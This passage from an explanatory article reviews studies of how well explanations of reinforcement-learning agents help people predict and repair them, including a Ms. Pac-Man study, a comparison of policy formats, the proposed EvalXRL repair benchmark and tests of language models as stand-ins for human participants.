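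It is less clear why the clips did best. They were the only explanation that let people watch the agent play, and no group watched ordinary clips, so any video of the agent might have worked as well. The comparison also left out reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and Towers had helped to develop the two methods that did best. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the instructions confusing, that the survey had no attention checks near the end, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

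### Do people know when they are wrong?

With the clips, people's confidence was a reasonable guide to whether they were right. Very confident people were right 60.3% of the time, compared with 31.2% for unconfident people. With descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were the least accurate, at 20.8%. Nearly half of the answers based on saliency maps were confident, and those confident answers were no more accurate than guesses.

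Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less useful. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the clips, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They gave their lowest rating to the predicted rewards, which produced the second-highest accuracy. A description such as "Move left" is easy to understand, and participants may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their ratings of how well they understood the explanations or how easily they could identify the goal.

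Neither prior knowledge of AI nor familiarity with Ms. Pac-Man predicted who would do well. Experience doesn't seem to help with language models either. The participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* were students, and 22 out of 28 used language models regularly, yet they gained much more confidence than accuracy. ACTER's complete explanations also raised confidence without helping people to correct crashes.

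### Do people prefer the format that helps them most?

The explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man study differed in information as well as format. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) changed only the format. Each of its 231 participants saw the complete policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway explained in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a short program.

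Participants watched four eight-second videos and predicted what the car would do next, such as moving right and speeding up. They then answered the same questions again with the explanation. The researchers scored the change in their answers, taking confidence into account:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

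Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who answers correctly with a confidence of 0.4 and then correctly again with 0.8 gains 0.4 points. If their second answer is instead wrong with a confidence of 0.8, they lose 1.2 points, so an explanation that makes people sure of a mistake gets a low score.

The tree worked best. The researchers estimated that people who saw it got over one more of the four questions right than people who saw either text. Compared with people who saw the simplified text, those who saw the tree also scored about 2.5 points higher, and those who saw the program scored about 1.4 points higher. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one participant called it "functionally useless"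 for the task. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

The tree and the program had a smaller advantage over the simplified text among people with less computer science experience, so the best format for an engineer may not be the best for a dispatcher. However, only 46 participants reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves.

The study gives stronger evidence about which format is better than about how much any of them helps. Participants answered the same questions twice, and all of them had an explanation the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The policy was also unusually easy to display. A person had specified it as a tree only three levels deep, so the explanation matched the policy exactly and fitted on a screen, unlike most trees copied from trained networks.

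The researchers also first showed half of the participants a video of the car crashing and the other half a video of it reaching a finish line, although the same policy was driving in both. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car but were no worse at predicting what it would do. The researchers did not test whether these participants could debug the policy by finding the rule that had caused the crash, although a reader of the tree might have been able to.

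### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Predicting an agent's actions and identifying its goal both help with debugging, but someone who can do both may still not know how to correct the agent. Gyevnar and Towers include task completion among their measures only for people who work alongside an agent, not for people debugging one. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed filling this gap with EvalXRL, a benchmark that measures how much an explanation method helps to repair a broken agent.

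The benchmark would work as follows:

1. The researchers plant a fault in the training code or the environment and train an agent with it.
2. A language model that can write and run code, which they call the coder, receives the broken agent, the source code and one explanation method.
3. The coder can use the method repeatedly, test its ideas, retrain the agent and submit a repair.
4. A separate system that the coder can't alter measures how well the repaired agent performs.

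The coder does not have to say what was wrong. Its repair score is the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Suppose the broken agent scores 20, an agent without the fault scores 100, and the repaired agent scores 68. The repair score is (68 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.6. The main score is limited to the range 0 to 1, but the researchers would also report it without these limits. A repair that lowered performance from 20 to 12 would then score −0.1.

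A good coder might have reached 0.6 anyway, so Rachum and colleagues plan to run the same task without an explanation method and subtract that score. If the coder reaches 0.5 on its own, the method gets credit for only 0.1. In another condition, the coder would receive a plain description of the fault. The researchers don't expect a perfect repair every time even then, because correcting a fault can be harder than finding it. They would repeat every combination of fault and method at least six times, since results vary from run to run.

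### Why the same behaviour can need different repairs

Four of the nine planned faults affect an agent that collects treasure on a six-by-six grid. A large treasure should be worth 10 points and a small one 1 point, and each fault makes the agent settle for small treasures:

- Training caps the rewards, so the agent cannot tell large treasures from small ones.
- A penalty for each step makes it better to hover near small treasures.
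- The discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99, so distant rewards hardly count.
- The large treasure is worth only 1.5 points.

Clips of these four agents might look much the same, but reward bars could separate some of them. If training caps the rewards, the bars for a large and a small treasure at the same distance should be equally tall. With the low discount factor, the large treasure's bar should be ten times as tall as the small one's at the same distance, but shrink rapidly as the treasure gets further away.

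If a 10-point treasure is three steps further away than a 1-point treasure, a discount factor of 0.99 makes it worth 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 9.7 times as much to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.3, it is worth only 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 times as much. A coder who mistook the low discount factor for a low reward could raise the large treasure to 40 points, and the agent would then prefer it by 1.08 to 1. If the large treasure were four steps further away, the ratio would drop to 0.32 and the agent would go back to the small one. This repair could still earn a respectable score, even though the coder had misunderstood the fault. The researchers acknowledge that a method might raise the score without improving anyone's understanding.

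The other faults are in two more realistic simulations. In a data centre, the agent that controls the cooling may have trained only on summer weather, receive temperature readings 5°C too high, or save energy from moment to moment by swinging its settings back and forth while the servers overheat. At a set of road junctions, the agent that controls the lights may have trained only on quiet traffic, or may switch the lights rapidly, which lets more cars pass each second but lengthens the queues.

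Some of these faults may be too easy for a coder that can read everything. A discount factor of 0.3 is unusual, and a language model could spot it without any explanation. Rachum and colleagues also warn that models may have seen similar bugs in their training data. If the coder does well on its own, an explanation can't improve its results much. Rachum and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, so a method that does well on them might do worse on the faults that occur in practice.

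### Could an explanation make the repair worse?

Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, at least one explanation method will lead to significantly worse repairs than no explanation. They expect this when an explanation accurately describes a symptom that is not the cause. In the data centre, for example, a saliency map might correctly show that the cooling agent relies on one temperature sensor. If the real problem is that the agent has never experienced winter, a coder could waste its time on the sensor. Some tools distracted AuditBench's investigator in a similar way.

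They also predict that different methods will suit different faults, so no single ranking will be enough. The four treasure faults make this plausible. A method that compares rewards can reveal that the large treasure is worth too little, but perhaps reveals much less when a sensor is wrong.

The plan starts with three or four methods, including reward decomposition, counterfactuals, saliency maps and the AXIS system for questioning a simulator. HIGHLIGHTS and decision trees may follow. Each method comes with its own instructions and examples, so a well-written guide could raise a method's score even if the method were no better. The researchers propose comparing a long and a short guide to measure this effect.

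The August paper contains a design but no results, and there appears to be no follow-up that reports any as of early December 2026. There is some evidence that the approach is feasible. Rachum and colleagues cite LEGIBLE, which found and corrected weaknesses in trained agents without retraining them and raised total reward by up to 273% on a simulated highway. But that test covered only one method, so it doesn't show whether another would have done better.

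### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Using a language model as the coder makes it affordable to repeat a repair hundreds of times, but the results may not apply to people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) investigated this by putting 14 language models through adapted versions of five user studies of explanations, none of them about reinforcement learning. They compared how each model's results and people's results ranked the explanations, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

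Agreement averaged 0.65 across all models and studies. It was highest, at 0.76, for a study of which explanations make people want to watch a recommended film. The study closest to debugging asked 70 healthcare professionals to improve a program's predictions by editing its training data. They did best with explanations of both the data and the program, followed by explanations of the data alone and then the program alone. For this study, agreement averaged 0.57 and was clearly better than none for only five of the 14 models.

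With three explanations to rank, a model that swaps one neighbouring pair still scores 0.5, and half of all possible orders give a positive score. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus each scored −0.50, which means they put two of the three pairs in the wrong order. Rachum and colleagues name Claude 4.8 Opus as a possible coder for EvalXRL. The estimate for Opus is very uncertain (−1.00 to 0.51), and editing data is a different task from repairing an agent, but its low score is still a reason to try several models before trusting a ranking.

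Kenny and colleagues also explain when a model can get the order right despite getting the scores wrong. Let μ be people's average score with an explanation and ε the model's error, which is how far its own score is above or below theirs. The model is certain to put explanations i and j in the right order if

$$|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 60 with one explanation and 50 with another, and a model scores 85 and 80. The model's scores are too high by 25 and 30 points, but it still ranks the explanations correctly because those errors differ by only 5 points, less than the 10-point gap between people's scores. If people had scored 52 and 50, the same errors would give the model 77 and 80 and reverse the order. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, a model might therefore reproduce the 30-point gap between clips and saliency maps but not the six-point gap between saliency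 maps and descriptions of the next action.

Other researchers have reached similar or more sceptical conclusions. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of an effect in a human experiment, but that models did not reliably reproduce its size. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions, and found that models' answers then differed from people's. This happened even with a model trained specifically on people's answers in psychological studies. They recommend checking models against people for every new use.

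Language models can also judge explanations by different criteria than people do. In the AXIS study, Claude 3.5 gave low ratings to explanations that left out raw data such as exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would find superfluous. When Llama used the simulator, Claude's ratings for satisfaction and similar qualities fell from 2.81 to 2.36 out of 5, even though those explanations helped Claude predict the cars' actions correctly much more often. So a language model's opinion of an explanation may be as poor a guide to its usefulness as a person's.

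Rachum and colleagues regard EvalXRL as a filter, not a substitute for studies with people. They argue that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, but one that helps a model might still not help a person. The first claim is doubtful for visual explanations, because people in the Ms. Pac-Man study learned most from video, and a coder that works mainly with text might get little from the same clips. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with software experience and comparing their judgements with the coder's.

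They also point out that the coder's results may matter in their own right, because language models are taking over some of the debugging that engineers used to do. The benchmark would then be useful to a company that uses a model to repair its agents. It would be less informative about domain experts and laypeople, who don't have the coder's tool for scoring attempts against the correct objective.
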